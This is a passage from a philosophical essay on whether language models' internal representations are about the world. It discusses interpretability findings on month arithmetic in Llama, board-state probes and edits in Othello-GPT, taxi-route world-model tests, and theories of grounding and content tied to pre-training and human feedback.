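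Engels and colleagues also moved the activation to points inside and outside the circle, where no day lies. They concluded that Mistral encodes the day in the angle. Other evidence suggests that the gaps between weekdays have meaning. In a late layer of Mistral, the activation for "very late on Monday" lay on Tuesday's side of Monday, and that for "very early on Monday" on Sunday's side.

These experiments show that the models use an activation's position on the circle to identify the day, but not that they use the order of the days. Moving Monday's activation to Thursday's point would have the same effect even if Mistral stored a separate list of answers for each of the seven positions.

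### Six months after August is 14

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) report in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama-3.1-8B finds the month six months after August by converting August to 8, adding 6 to get 14, and converting 14 to February, rather than by moving around the circle of months.

The pattern of mistakes already suggests this. On a circle, the three-month step from November to February is no harder than the one from January to April. Feucht and colleagues numbered the months from January and the days from Monday. They asked about intervals of up to two full cycles and separated the questions that pass the end of the cycle from those that do not.

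| Task | Accuracy within the cycle | Accuracy past its end |
|---|---|---|
| Months | 100% | 55.0% |
| Weekdays | 95.2% | 64.9% |
| Hours | 100% | 60.6% |

The researchers used *distributed alignment search* to find where the calculation happens. This method looks for a few directions in the model's activations that carry one variable in the calculation. Suppose researchers copy part of the activation from "six months after October" into the model's run on "two months after April". If that part carries the starting month, the answer should become December, two months after October. An optimizer adjusts the directions so that such swaps give the predicted answer as often as possible, and the researchers test the result on new pairs of prompts.

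At the last token, just before the feed-forward network of layer 18, eight directions carried the starting month and eight carried the interval. Over 90% of swaps gave the predicted answer. Just after that network, swapping the starting month worked far less often, and a set of directions for the answer appeared. The same happened in ordinary addition. Llama has a circle at the token for the starting month throughout its layers, but Feucht and colleagues could not reliably find a circle for the answer at the last token until layers 22 to 25, after the sum was complete.

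They then copied activations between tasks. When they copied the answer from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model wrote "February". This worked about as often as the model answers comparable questions correctly on its own. When they copied from "six months after August" into an addition problem, the model wrote 14, or sometimes 114, in over 60% of cases, and never wrote a month. The extra hundred may appear because calendar sums never need a hundreds digit.

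Sums of 3 and 15 both lead to March, but when Feucht and colleagues copied the activations for these sums into an addition problem, the model produced different numbers. This is the strongest evidence against the circle, because 3 and 15 would be the same point on a circle of twelve. Even when the model answered the month question wrong, the copied activation produced the correct sum in 63% of cases, such as 30 for "twenty months after October". In those cases, the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum to a month.

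The numbers themselves are on circles, but not the calendar's. The model represents a sum n with several "clock hands", each of which makes a full turn every T steps:

(cos 2πn/T, sin 2πn/T), for T = 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100

For n = 14, the hand with a period of 10 is four-tenths of the way round, the same position as for 4 and 24. The hand with a period of 20 is seven-tenths of the way round, which separates 14 from 4 and 24. These periods suit decimal numbers, and none of them is 7, 12 or 24.

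Feucht and colleagues fitted probes for these hands using only addition problems, then used the probes to steer answers about months, days and hours. For example, setting the sum for "four months after March" to 6 instead of 7 should change July to June. The steering worked on average but was inconsistent on individual prompts, and they had to make the hands ten times their normal length. They take this to mean that the hands alone do not fully determine what later layers do.

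The evidence from neurons is stronger. In layer 18, 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the layer, write to the directions that carry the sum. Setting these neurons to zero reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while zeroing all the others in the layer reduced it only to 86%. Almost all the neurons that matter for months, weekdays and hours are among these 28.

The result is less clear for weekdays. One experiment's data fit best if Monday is 5 and another's if Saturday is 0, and the researchers do not claim to know how Llama numbers the days. They also tested only one model and only questions that count forwards. The model might use the circle to answer other questions, such as how many months lie between July and September.

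### A circle can be present but idle

Feucht and colleagues weaken the claim that the circle is the basic unit of the calculation, but they do not contradict Engels and colleagues' measurements. The two studies are compatible if the model identifies the starting month from its position on the circle in the early layers, converts that month to a number, and uses the number in the addition. August's position would then identify the month, but the addition would not depend on August lying between July and September.

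The points on the circle thus work as labels, but their distances and order contribute nothing to the sum. This would be unsurprising if the circle comes from co-occurrence statistics, as Karkada and colleagues argue, because a model that learned its vectors from text would then acquire the circle whether or not any later step needed it.

The decimal clock hands are a better example of a model using a relation. When the model computes 18 + 4, several neurons with the same period each add a vector, and together these vectors point to the correct angle for 22. Neurons with period 10 respond in the same way to 6 and 16, which have the same remainder when divided by 10. The model gets sums right because relations among the angles match relations among numbers. It therefore uses a structural correspondence, but one that concerns arithmetic rather than the calendar.

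In another example of a model using its geometry, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that one of the company's Claude models tracks the number of characters in the current line along a curve. The model compares that position with the line's usual width to determine when to start a new line. This comparison relates two of the model's states, as Mallory's standard requires. But the character count and line width are features of the text, so the result is evidence that the model uses the geometry, not that the geometry has distal content.

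The colour results described earlier come from probes, similarity comparisons and models' ratings. None of these methods requires changing an activation, so the results leave open whether any model uses its colour geometry. A first test would be to move the activation for "red" part of the way around the hue loop towards "yellow", then ask the model for the colour's name, its complement and the result of mixing it with blue. If the loop's order matters, the answers should pass through those for orange as the activation moves. A clear loop may contribute only labels, as the months show.

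### Using a state and using a relation

If changing an activation changes the output, the model is sensitive to that activation. To be sensitive to a relation, the effect must also depend on how the activation relates to others. A model could arrange its cities in a map and still treat each one as a separate entry, like the responses of Artiga's light-sensitive cell. Swapping one city's activation for another's cannot rule this out, because it only replaces one entry with another.

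Gradual edits are more informative. In Heinzerling and Inui's experiments, the birth years the model gives change in roughly the right order as the edit grows, which would not be expected if the model stored them as a list of unrelated entries. But the direction of the edit still came from a probe, and a model could have a rough order of eras without having a timeline.

A stricter test would put two items in the same prompt, for example by asking the model whether Oslo or Rome is further north. Researchers could push Rome's activation north in small steps and record when the answer changes. If the model compares latitudes, the answer should change when Rome's predicted latitude passes Oslo's. Pushing Oslo north first should increase the push Rome needs by a matching amount. If the model relies on separate facts about each city, the two pushes should not offset each other in this way. Neither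 Gurnee and Tegmark nor Chen and colleagues tried this.

Even a clear result would not show whether the model succeeds because the relation matches geography or because it matches what people write, since the two nearly always agree for places and dates. Board games allow a cleaner test, because the rules determine exactly which moves should become legal when a researcher changes the model's representation of the board.

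## Board states in models trained on game transcripts

Othello is a game for two players, Black and White, on a board of 64 squares. Four discs start in the centre, black on D4 and E5 and white on D5 and E4, and Black moves first. Each new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of the same colour, and the trapped discs change colour. If Black opens at C5, the white disc on D5 lies between C5 and E5 and turns black. White can then reply only at C4, C6 or E6.

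If we turned D5 white again, White could play B5, C4, D3, E6 or F5, but no longer C6. No real game reaches this position, because the first move always turns a disc, but the rules still determine which moves are legal in it.

### Sixty tokens and no rules

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer to continue Othello transcripts such as "C5 C4 D3". They built on work by Shubham Toshniwal and colleagues, whose 2021 model learned legal chess moves from transcripts and seemed to track the board, although that team did not look for a representation of the board inside the model. The Othello model has 60 tokens, one for each square except the four in the centre. The tokens start as random vectors, so the network is not given the fact that C4 is next to B4, and it never receives the rules or a picture of the board.

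Li and colleagues trained one version on 20 million simulated games of random legal moves and another on roughly 110,000 games between tournament players. On new games, the top choice was illegal 0.01% of the time for the first version, 5.17% for the second, and 93.29% for an untrained network. To rule out memorization, they trained another copy on simulated games, leaving out those that open with C5, a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was still only 0.02%.

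### Decoding and editing the board

An Othello transcript does not record the current colours of the discs. As Beckmann and Queloz point out, a chess move list shows fairly directly that a black knight stands on D4, but an Othello disc can change colour many times after it is placed. Li and colleagues fitted probes that classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty from the activation at the last move. The table gives the lowest error rate in any layer.

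| Probe | Untrained network | Tournament games | Simulated games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 23.6% | 20.4% |
| Small neural network | 25.4% | 9.4% | 1.7% |

The linear probes learned little from training. On average, about half the squares are occupied, so a probe that could tell occupied squares from empty ones but had to guess the colours would be wrong about a quarter of the time. The nonlinear probes did far better, but a flexible probe might be computing the board state on its own instead of reading it from the model.

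To test whether the model uses its representation of the board, Li and colleagues changed the last move's activation in small steps until the probe classified one square differently. They had to repeat the edit in every layer from the fourth on, because later layers otherwise restored some of the original board using the earlier moves. They then counted the illegal moves among the model's top N predictions and the legal moves missing from them, where N is the number of legal moves on the edited board.

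Across 1,000 edits to reachable positions, the edited model's predictions averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 for the unedited model on the same boards. For another 1,000 edits, to positions that no legal game can reach, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. No training transcript led to any of these unreachable boards, yet the edited model's predictions followed the rules of the game on them.

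Editing the model's internal board is a better test than any of the edits to cities or birth years, because one edit makes some moves legal and others illegal, and the model has to get both right. The edits also show that the model's success depends on its internal board matching the real one, since after an edit it makes moves that are illegal on the real board.

### "Mine" and "yours"

Li and colleagues concluded that the model represents the board nonlinearly. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same model but labeled each disc by whether it belonged to the player whose turn it was ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), rather than by color. Linear probes trained on these labels classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with about 75% for black and white.

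Algebra explains the difference. Let s be 1 if a disc is "mine" and −1 if it is "yours", and let t be 1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's. The disc is black when s = t and white otherwise. A linear probe on s and t computes a score a·s + b·t + k, which should be positive for black discs and negative for white ones.

| Turn | Disc | Score | Required sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | mine (black) | a + b + k | positive |
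| White | yours (black) | −a − b + k | positive |
| Black | yours (white) | −a + b + k | negative |
| White | mine (white) | a − b + k | negative |

The first two scores sum to 2k, so k must be positive, but the last two also sum to 2k, so k must be negative. So no linear probe can recover the colour from these two numbers, although a small neural network can by combining them nonlinearly.

Editing also became simpler. Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the "mine", "yours" or "empty" direction to the activation in each layer, without a step-by-step search. Flipping a disc this way left 0.10 errors on average, about the same as the earlier method, and erasing a disc left 0.02.

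The model represented the board, but the linear probes for black and white failed because they tested a relation that the model does not encode directly. Nanda and colleagues warn against projecting human categories onto models, and give the example of a neuron whose activity equals the square of the distance between two objects. We could call it a nonlinear code for distance or a linear code for squared distance, which appears in Newton's law of gravitation. The probes for latitude and longitude that failed on unseen continents may have had the same problem.

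Searching for better labels is risky because, as Newman showed, we can always find a match if we have enough freedom in choosing relations. This objection doesn't apply to the Othello labels because they come from the rules of the game. Which moves are legal depends on whose turn it is, and the rules treat a white disc on White's turn the same way as a black disc on Black's turn. The labels also predicted the effects of edits that were not used to fit the probes.

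The "mine" and "yours" code does not quite match the board, however, because a disc that keeps its colour still switches between "mine" and "yours" when the turn passes.

### When the model has a board but does not use it

In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) found the same code in much smaller models. Even a network with one layer and one attention head chose legal moves about 95% of the time, and probes read the board from it about as accurately as from the first layer of the full model (91%). But replacing the board encoded in the one-layer model with a different one had little effect on its predictions. In a four-layer model, the replacement worked much as it did in the eight-layer model.

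In the eight-layer model, the replacement worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. It had almost no effect in the last two layers, where the probes were most accurate. Hazineh and colleagues suggest that the model finishes computing the board state in the middle layers and uses it there, so later changes come too late to affect its output. High probe accuracy in a layer therefore doesn't show that the model uses the board state there.

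Similarly, Nanda and colleagues found that from about move 30, the model often had all the legal moves right in an earlier layer than it had the whole board right, and that this became more common towards the end of the game. As the board fills up, each empty square becomes more likely to be a legal move, so a cruder method may be enough to predict the legal moves. Editing the model's board representation still changed its predictions in late positions, with an average of 0.11 errors compared with 1.99 without the edit. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the model contains several mechanisms and that only some of them use the board representation.

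### Chess, and seven models of Othello

Adam Karvonen extended this work to chess in 2024, using a language model trained on transcripts of real games. He reported that linear probes could read the board state from the model's activations, and that editing this internal board state changed the model's moves. The model also estimated the players' skill, which helps predict their next moves.

*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) trained seven models on Othello, including GPT-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. When trained on all the simulated games, every model chose an illegal move less than 0.1% of the time. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, error rates rose to between 2.8% and 6.2%. Pretraining on ordinary text usually hurt performance.

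They also aligned the activations of pairs of models with a single linear map, sometimes without specifying which positions corresponded. After alignment, average similarity was between 69% and 97%. They take this as evidence that the models learn the board, and as a counterexample to Bender and Koller, because a model trained only on moves could identify the right places on a board.

The alignment does not show that the models represent the board correctly, because it only compares models with one another. Similarly, a bilingual dictionary links words to other words, not to the things they describe. The models in this comparison were trained on only 20,000 games each. Models trained on that many simulated games still produced illegal moves 24% to 38% of the time, so two models can closely resemble each other without representing the board correctly.

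Yuan and Søgaard also found that the vector closest to the predicted move's vector was that of a neighboring square on the board. Beckmann and Queloz report something similar for the probes' directions, which form a rough grid when plotted in two dimensions. This resemblance is separate from the one that the edits tested. The edits show that the model uses what is on each square, but not that it uses the closeness of the directions for neighboring squares such as C4 and D4.

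Beckmann and Queloz accept that this remains untested. Li and colleagues found a jumbled grid in probes fitted to an untrained network, so part of the grid may come from the probing method. Co-occurrence could explain the rest, as it does for the months. A legal move is always next to an occupied square, so neighbouring squares tend to appear close together in transcripts.

### Hundreds of local rules

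OthelloGPT cannot update the board one move at a time, as a person following a game does, because it has eight layers and a game can last 60 moves. Lin and colleagues (2024) concluded in an interim report, *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, that the model probably combines many independent rules instead, each about a small part of the board.

One such rule is that if a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to that player. The rule is often right, because the move may well have trapped the discs beside it. When it is wrong, later layers correct the result, so the model's estimate for a square often moves back and forth from layer to layer before it settles.

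Other rules use the board state. There are 1,036 arrangements of discs along a line that can make a move legal. Lin and colleagues found 610 neurons that each fire almost exactly when at least one of a small group of these arrangements is present. Other neurons respond to the number of moves played so far, which helps predict legal moves because edge and corner squares rarely become legal early in the game. The researchers could not rule out that the model also contains one compact algorithm.

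Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, fitted a short decision tree to each neuron to predict its activity from questions such as "is E2 empty?". In the sixth of the model's eight layers, the trees explained more than 70% of the variance in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons.

Singh and colleagues then switched off the neurons that the trees linked to one way of making a move legal, such as a particular diagonal. For squares outside the centre, this cut the move's probability to below a tenth of its original value in 34% of positions where that line made the move legal, compared with 8% where a different line did. The neurons do roughly what the trees describe, but the probability usually did not fall that far, so other mechanisms must contribute. Singh and colleagues mention one that other researchers found in 2025, which tracks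 changes of ownership across the whole game and cannot be written as short rules.

A model can have both a bag of rules and an internal board, because the rules about A4 and its neighbours write to a common set of directions, and the neurons that detect legal lines read from them. Local rules may even explain why the model copes with impossible boards, since a board can be impossible as a whole while each of its lines is ordinary. The analysis does undermine the idea that the model discovered the rules of Othello as a player would state them, in a general form that covers every square and direction, since each detector covers only particular squares. If that is how the model works, the grid formed by the probes' directions might have no function, like the circle of months in calendar arithmetic.

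### Two routes to the same position

A more serious challenge is whether the model's states form one coherent world. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) observe that predicting legal next moves is a weak test of this. They imagine a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, until every column is full. A model that always gives each column a probability of one in seven contains no information about the board, yet it predicts only legal moves in more than 99% of positions.

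They propose two stricter tests for any domain with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. The first is *compression*. The moves "column 1, column 2" and "column 2, column 1" leave the same number of discs in each column, so a model should allow the same continuations after both. The second is *distinction*. If column 3 holds 998 of a possible 1,000 discs in one game and 999 in another, the next move can be column 3 in both, but a model that tracks the columns should allow "3, 3" only in the first.

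Vafa and colleagues applied these tests to transformers trained on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan, a network of 4,580 intersections. The models nearly always gave a valid next turn and usually found the shortest route, and a probe could read the taxi's location from their activations, but the models did badly on the new tests. The street map the researchers reconstructed from the models' output contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that do not exist, and route planning broke down when the researchers forced detours.

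They also tested the two Othello models by forcing moves that the models had not chosen. The model trained on simulated games almost always continued to play legally, while the one trained on tournament games failed at once. Tournament players seldom make bad moves, so its training data included few of the positions that follow them. Random play reaches all sorts of positions, so a model trained on it needs an internal board that works for all of them. Most of the best evidence for an internal board comes from the model trained on these unusually varied transcripts. Ordinary text is more like the tournament games, since people choose what to write for particular reasons and cover only a small part of what could be said.

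In 2025, Keyon Vafa and others studied *inductive bias*, the way a trained model extrapolates when researchers adapt it to a new task with little data. They reported that models trained on the orbits of planets predicted the orbits well but did not apply Newton's laws to related tasks. Their adapted Othello models tended to confuse different boards that allow the same next moves, as one would expect if training had rewarded only the distinctions that matter for predicting the next token.

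### What a transcript fixes

Everything in these experiments depends on an unusual feature of board games. If m₁, …, mₜ are the moves so far, the board is a function of them, and the legal moves are a function of the board:

board = F(m₁, …, mₜ)
legal moves = L(board)

The rules of Othello supply F and L, and together with a correct and complete transcript they determine the board. Text about cities doesn't determine the facts about them, because it omits most of those facts and gets some wrong. Every guidebook might place a village on the wrong side of a border, but a correct and complete list of Othello moves cannot imply a false board.

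For this reason, the model's board may seem to be only a summary of its input. A program that checks whether a sentence has an even number of letters computes a fact about the sentence, and we wouldn't say it knows about anything beyond the text. Perhaps "D5 is mine" is likewise a complicated fact about the transcript.

The simple form of the textual reading, on which the model's states are about tokens and how people use them, does not fit the centre squares. D4, D5, E4 and E5 are occupied from the start, so no player ever moves there and the vocabulary has no tokens for them. The probes still read their colours, so the model has states for these squares that cannot be about the use of their names.

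A state can also be computable from the input without being about the input. A navigator who knows a ship's starting point can work out its position from a log of headings, speeds and times, and mark it on a chart. The mark is computed from the log, but it is about where the ship is. We can tell because the crew use it to avoid rocks, and because it is wrong if a current carries the ship off course, even when the log is accurate.

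In Othello, the transcript determines the board. The model can still make errors, as when the rule about A4 assigns a disc to the wrong player, but we can describe every such error equally well as a mistake about the board or as a mistake in working out what the transcript implies.

A defender of the textual reading could say that the state represents a class of transcripts, all those that allow the same continuations. By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, on which Vafa and colleagues base their tests, these classes match the positions of the game one for one, except that positions with the same possible continuations share a class. The two descriptions therefore pick out the same structure, so interventions on ordinary positions cannot provide evidence for one over the other.

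Discs that no longer affect which moves are legal offer one way to test whether a model tracks the board or only the possible continuations. When the board is full, the colours of the discs decide who has won but affect no future move, and some discs can stop affecting legality earlier in the game. A model that tracks the board should still represent these colours correctly, but tracking continuations doesn't require it. Nanda and colleagues found that their probes became less accurate near the end of the game. This is what we would expect if the model tracks only continuations, but they also suggest that late boards may simply be harder to compute.

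Researchers could also generate games on a correct board but miscopy one move in some of the transcripts, writing C4 where the player had moved to C6. The later moves would follow the true board, so some of them would be illegal on the board that the transcript implies. A model trained on many such transcripts would predict better if it used the later moves to infer that the transcript contained an error. Probes could then show whether the model's representation of C4 continues to match the transcript or changes to match the true board.

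### Games that nobody played

The simulated games had no players, discs or table, which may seem to rule out distal content. A story from Kenneth Li, retold by Beckmann and Queloz, makes distal content seem obvious. A crow outside a window hears two friends call out their moves and starts to call out legal moves of its own. Someone finds seeds on its perch laid out in the pattern of the board, and when they rearrange the seeds, the crow's next call fits the new arrangement. But the story includes a real board for the seeds to represent. To match the simulated games, the friends would have to read moves from a random list, with no board in the room.

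It isn't clear that the lack of a physical board matters much. When two people play by post without setting up a board, D5 is still either black or not. A position is abstract, and a physical board is one way of keeping track of it. The program that generated the games must also have worked out which moves were legal at every step, so its memory probably contained something that corresponded to the position and affected the transcripts, as the season affects what people write in December.

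Theories that tie content to causal origin would nevertheless separate the two Othello models. The tournament transcripts go back to people making moves in actual matches, and the simulated ones do not. The model with the real matches behind it has the less accurate board. A structural theory would favour the other one, and would say that its states represent positions in the game, though not any particular set of discs. (The transcripts also leave it open which corner is which, since some rotations and reflections leave the starting position unchanged. This is the symmetry problem again.)

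### From boards to ordinary text

The Othello work shows that training a network to predict the next token can produce an internal variable that appears nowhere in the tokens, and that later processing can depend on it. Static word associations were largely enough to recover the rough map of the world, but an average of the moves' vectors could not recover the board, because the same moves in a different order can leave different colours on it.

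How far this extends is less certain. Beckmann and Queloz compare Othello-GPT to a fruit fly, a simple organism that biologists study because it is convenient. Othello is a closed game with a finite number of states, and the transcript records every move. Lin and colleagues add that the network, with 25 million parameters, seems much too large for the task and can hold rules that a model of ordinary language might not have room for. A language model also has to predict text about millions of topics, and an accurate internal map of any one of them improves few of its predictions.

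The players' skill in Karvonen's chess model is a better analogy for the location of a city than the board is. The moves do not determine a player's skill, since a strong player can have a bad day, so the model can only estimate it from the transcript. Its estimate of the player's skill can be wrong even if the transcript is accurate and the model has made good use of it.

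## Success at what: facts or likely words

Training rewarded Karvonen's chess model for predicting moves, not for judging players correctly, though an estimate of the players' skill helped it predict. The success that training rewards can therefore differ from what a state seems to be about. Judging success relevance, or whether a model succeeds because its states match the world, requires first specifying what the model is succeeding at.

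Williams points out that the octopus problem returns here in a new form. If a system's tasks limit what it can represent, and a text-only model's tasks involve only text, its states may represent only text, however well they match the globe. The abstract of the 2025 preprint presents this as the main challenge. In the abstract of the 2026 version in *Mind & Language*, Williams calls it "a live empirical possibility" that structural correspondences give text-only models content about the world. The difficulty is now to rule out more deflationary contents, such as patterns in word use.

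### A capital that moves

When a model completes "The capital of Poland is" with "Warsaw", we could say that it has answered a question about Poland correctly, which treats the words as meaningful and compares them with the facts. We could also say that it has produced the likeliest continuation of a string of tokens, which compares its output only with what people write.

The same outputs nearly always succeed under both descriptions of the model's task. To separate the two, Williams imagines that Poland officially moves its capital to Kraków. Until the news spreads, most people would still complete "The capital of Poland is" with "Warsaw", and so would a model that hasn't been retrained. The model would then fail if its task is to name the capital, but succeed if its task is to predict the likely next word.

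Nothing inside the model has changed. Its geometry fits the facts about capitals slightly worse than it did the day before, but still fits people's usage just as well. Whether the model has made a mistake depends on whether its task is to represent the facts or to predict likely words.

### What training reinforces

Williams follows Shea in counting an outcome as a success if outcomes of that kind reinforced the behaviour in the past. For Shea, this reinforcement can come from natural selection, learning from feedback, or the behaviour helping an individual organism survive. Language models learn from feedback, which differs between the stages of training.

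In pre-training, the stage that produces a base model, the feedback is the token that came next in the corpus. If the corpus contains a false sentence, training pushes the model towards it as strongly as it would towards a true one. True continuations are often likely, but their truth does not affect the adjustment. Williams concludes that a base model's task is to produce probable continuations.

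Many chatbots then go through *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. Reviewers compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and developers use these comparisons to train a second network, the reward model, which scores answers. Developers then adjust the language model to write answers that score highly. They may ask reviewers to judge honesty as well as helpfulness, so an answer can score lower because it is false. Williams argues that the tasks of such a model can include giving true answers. After the move to Kraków, "Warsaw" would be a success for a base model and a failure for the chatbot built from it.

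Anyone who grounds content in history has to accept that an activation's content can change even if the activation doesn't, which is odd. Gurnee and Tegmark found their world map in base Llama-2 models. If post-training left that map unchanged, the activation for "Lisbon" could still go from being about a word to being about a city.

Patrick Butlin argued in *Sharing Our Concepts with Machines* (2023) that language models perform only linguistic tasks and so can't represent concrete objects, whereas chatbots may perform tasks that concern the world. Williams agrees that language models and chatbots have different tasks, but thinks that a correspondence with the world could still explain success at a linguistic task.

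Jacqueline Harding, also writing in 2023, lets researchers define the task by choosing a measure of performance. They then check whether disturbing an internal state makes performance worse. This makes experiments easy to design, but if one researcher measures truth and another measures probability, they could assign different contents to the same state. In 2024, Ilker Yildirim and L. A. Paul required more of a world model, that it enable accurate planning and rewarding actions in the real world. Taken strictly, that would exclude a text-only model unless we count the actions of the people who read its answers.

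### Adjusting the geometry both ways

Knowing a model's task does not tell us how the model performs it. Williams gives the example of a base model continuing a passage by someone who knows little geography. The model might start from the true capital and then adjust its answer, or it might go straight from "Poland" to a likely word without any step that tracks which cities are capitals.

Williams proposes changing the geometry of one layer in two ways and comparing the effects. One change brings the geometry closer to the facts, so that Australia stands to Canberra as France stands to Paris. The other brings it closer to the statistics of words, so that Australia stands to Sydney as France stands to Paris, because "Australia" probably occurs more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra". The same test works for Nigeria, with Abuja and Lagos. The change that improves the model's performance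 more shows which match the model was exploiting, and loosening that match should harm performance more than loosening the other. Researchers should score a base model by the probability it gives to the words people write, and a model trained with human feedback by the truth of its answers.

The choice between Canberra and Sydney is a weak test of whether a model has learned facts or likely words. In sentences about capitals, people mostly write "Canberra", while "Sydney" is more likely in sentences such as "Our flight to Australia landed in". A model that had learned only which words follow which contexts would get both right. Pushing Australia towards Canberra might therefore help with the first kind of sentence and hurt with the second, so the result would depend on the mixture of sentences in the test. On a serious version of the textual reading, the model has learned what people write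 about capitals, which nearly always agrees with the facts.

A better test would use facts that people state wrongly but that can be inferred from other parts of the text. For example, writers might keep saying "the capital, Warsaw" out of habit while news reports mention ministers, embassies and parliamentary votes in Kraków. If a model uses a representation of which city is the capital, shifting that representation towards Kraków should improve its predictions about embassies, ministers and votes together, much as one edit to the represented Othello board changed several legal moves at once. If it relies on separate word patterns, improving each prediction should take a separate change.

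Nobody appears to have run either test. Chen and colleagues came closest when they moved the models' activations for cities towards and away from the cities' true coordinates. Williams gives two reasons why their result does not show which correspondence the models use. First, Chen and colleagues scored answers against the true country, although neither model was trained on human feedback. Second, they adjusted only the match with geography, not the match with word statistics.

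The choice of score probably made little difference, because "Japan" is both the true and the likely way to complete a sentence that locates Tokyo. But for the same reason, the questions could not separate the two hypotheses. The missing comparison is a more serious problem. Researchers could make one using Barenholtz's article vectors, since a probe on them gives a rough location for each place. They could push each city's activation towards its position in the atlas and, separately, by the same distance towards the position that the article vectors imply. Even if the push towards the atlas position worked better, the result would be ambiguous, because transformers learn much richer word patterns than the article vectors contain, and these patterns may agree with the atlas.

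### The vector grounding problem

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad posed the *symbol grounding problem* in 1990. He imagined someone who knows no language trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Each definition leads only to more symbols, so the symbols mean something only to outside readers. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, the philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière raise the same problem for the vectors of a neural network.

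"The Vector Grounding Problem" distinguishes five things that people call grounding. A word can be linked to perception and action, to other words, to the shared understanding of speakers, or to a database of facts, but these four links all join one representation to another. Only the fifth, *referential grounding*, connects a representation to the thing it is about.

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that referential grounding requires a state to carry information about something in the world, perhaps through a long and indirect chain, and to have a suitable history of selection. For example, some cells in the visual cortex respond to edges in a scene, and natural selection favoured them because they do. Firing when there is no edge is therefore an error. Without that history, firing would still correlate with edges, but no particular firing would be an error.

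Training on images, or having a body, is neither necessary nor sufficient for referential grounding. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a brain implant that records everything a person sees, hears and does over a lifetime. A network trained on millions of these recordings to predict the next few seconds would probably talk far better than a model trained on text, because the recordings preserve much more of the world's structure. But it would still only be predicting the next item in a sequence that other people's lives produced, which is not enough for referential grounding.

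They think that text-only models can be grounded through training on human preferences, which gives a model functions that involve the world because it rewards answers that fit the facts. In a revised version they add that pre-training alone may select for states with content about the world in limited domains. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) reports that they also suggest a model may gain such functions from examples in its prompt. This is the least convincing of the three proposals for a history-based theory, because a prompt leaves the weights unchanged and it is hard to say what has been selected.

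Coelho Mollo and Millière's account overlaps with Williams's on human feedback but gives structure a smaller role. They expect models to learn from text an arrangement of representations that roughly matches how colours and directions are arranged. They point out that indefinitely many networks of representations are coherent, so something beyond coherence must pick out the one that fits our world. They require a system to exploit a structural match, but Williams notes that they do not fully explain how to establish that it does.

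Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that language models meet key conditions of informational, causal, structural and teleosemantic theories of content, rather than choosing between these theories. For the structural theories, they appeal to isomorphisms between models' states and the world. A *teleosemantic* theory explains what a state is about by its function, which usually comes from a history of selection, and here they treat training as the selection process.

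Since nobody knows which theory is right, this is a sensible way to argue that models have representations of some kind, but the theories may still disagree about what those representations are about. An isomorphism could link a model's states to countries and capitals while the model's training history links those states to likely words. After the move to Kraków, the state for Poland would be wrong according to the structural theory and right according to the teleosemantic one.

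### Raters and their beliefs

Williams's argument about human feedback depends on raters rewarding true answers because they are true. But a rater can reward only what she believes is true, or what sounds right. If she has not heard about Kraków, she will approve of "Warsaw". The table shows how a model that always answers "Warsaw" would do at three tasks.

| Task | Before the move | After the move, before the news spreads | Once everyone knows |
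|---|---|---|---|
| Name the capital | Success | Failure | Failure |
| Predict the likely word | Success | Success | Failure |
| Satisfy raters who answer from memory | Success | Success | Failure |

Satisfying these raters is no different here from predicting likely words. Raters who look answers up would bring the third task closer to naming the capital, so the content of a chatbot's states could depend on the instructions its raters received. The reward model adds another step, because training adjusts the language model using the reward model's scores, which are high for anything that resembles the answers raters preferred.

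*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) concludes that activations in pre-trained models represent co-occurrence statistics, and that fine-tuning redirects them towards human beliefs, not the world. It also claims that a system can understand things without having states directed at the world, so on this view the lack of content about the world matters less than one might expect.

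Williams could reply that raters make different mistakes. One wrongly believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia and another that it is Melbourne, but those who are right all say Canberra. Over thousands of ratings, the truth explains which answers gain approval better than any one rater's beliefs do. This reply fails for mistakes that nearly everyone shares, such as the one about Kraków. It also applies to pre-training, which weakens the distinction Williams wants to draw between pre-training and training on ratings. False sentences about Australia's capital name various cities, while true ones all name Canberra, so "Canberra" is the most likely continuation largely because it is true. The remaining difference is that raters can check an answer, whereas pre-training only compares tokens.

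*Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) argues that the raters' influence counts against models representing the world. People can alter the corpus and the ratings as they like, so nothing guarantees that a model's states keep their relation to the facts. But this shows only that a learner can be misled when people corrupt its source of information. A student whose teachers lie to him about the French Revolution has false beliefs about the Revolution, not true beliefs about his teachers.

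In *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, Cojocariu (2026) replies to Coelho Mollo and Millière. One objection is that the selection history of language models gets its link to the world from human raters. This is fair, but borrowed content might still be enough, as the comparison with testimony suggests. A second objection is that grounding is not a linguistic relation, so any attempt to specify it in language produces only another concept about grounding. This is too strong, because biologists can describe digestion correctly even though their descriptions don't digest anything.

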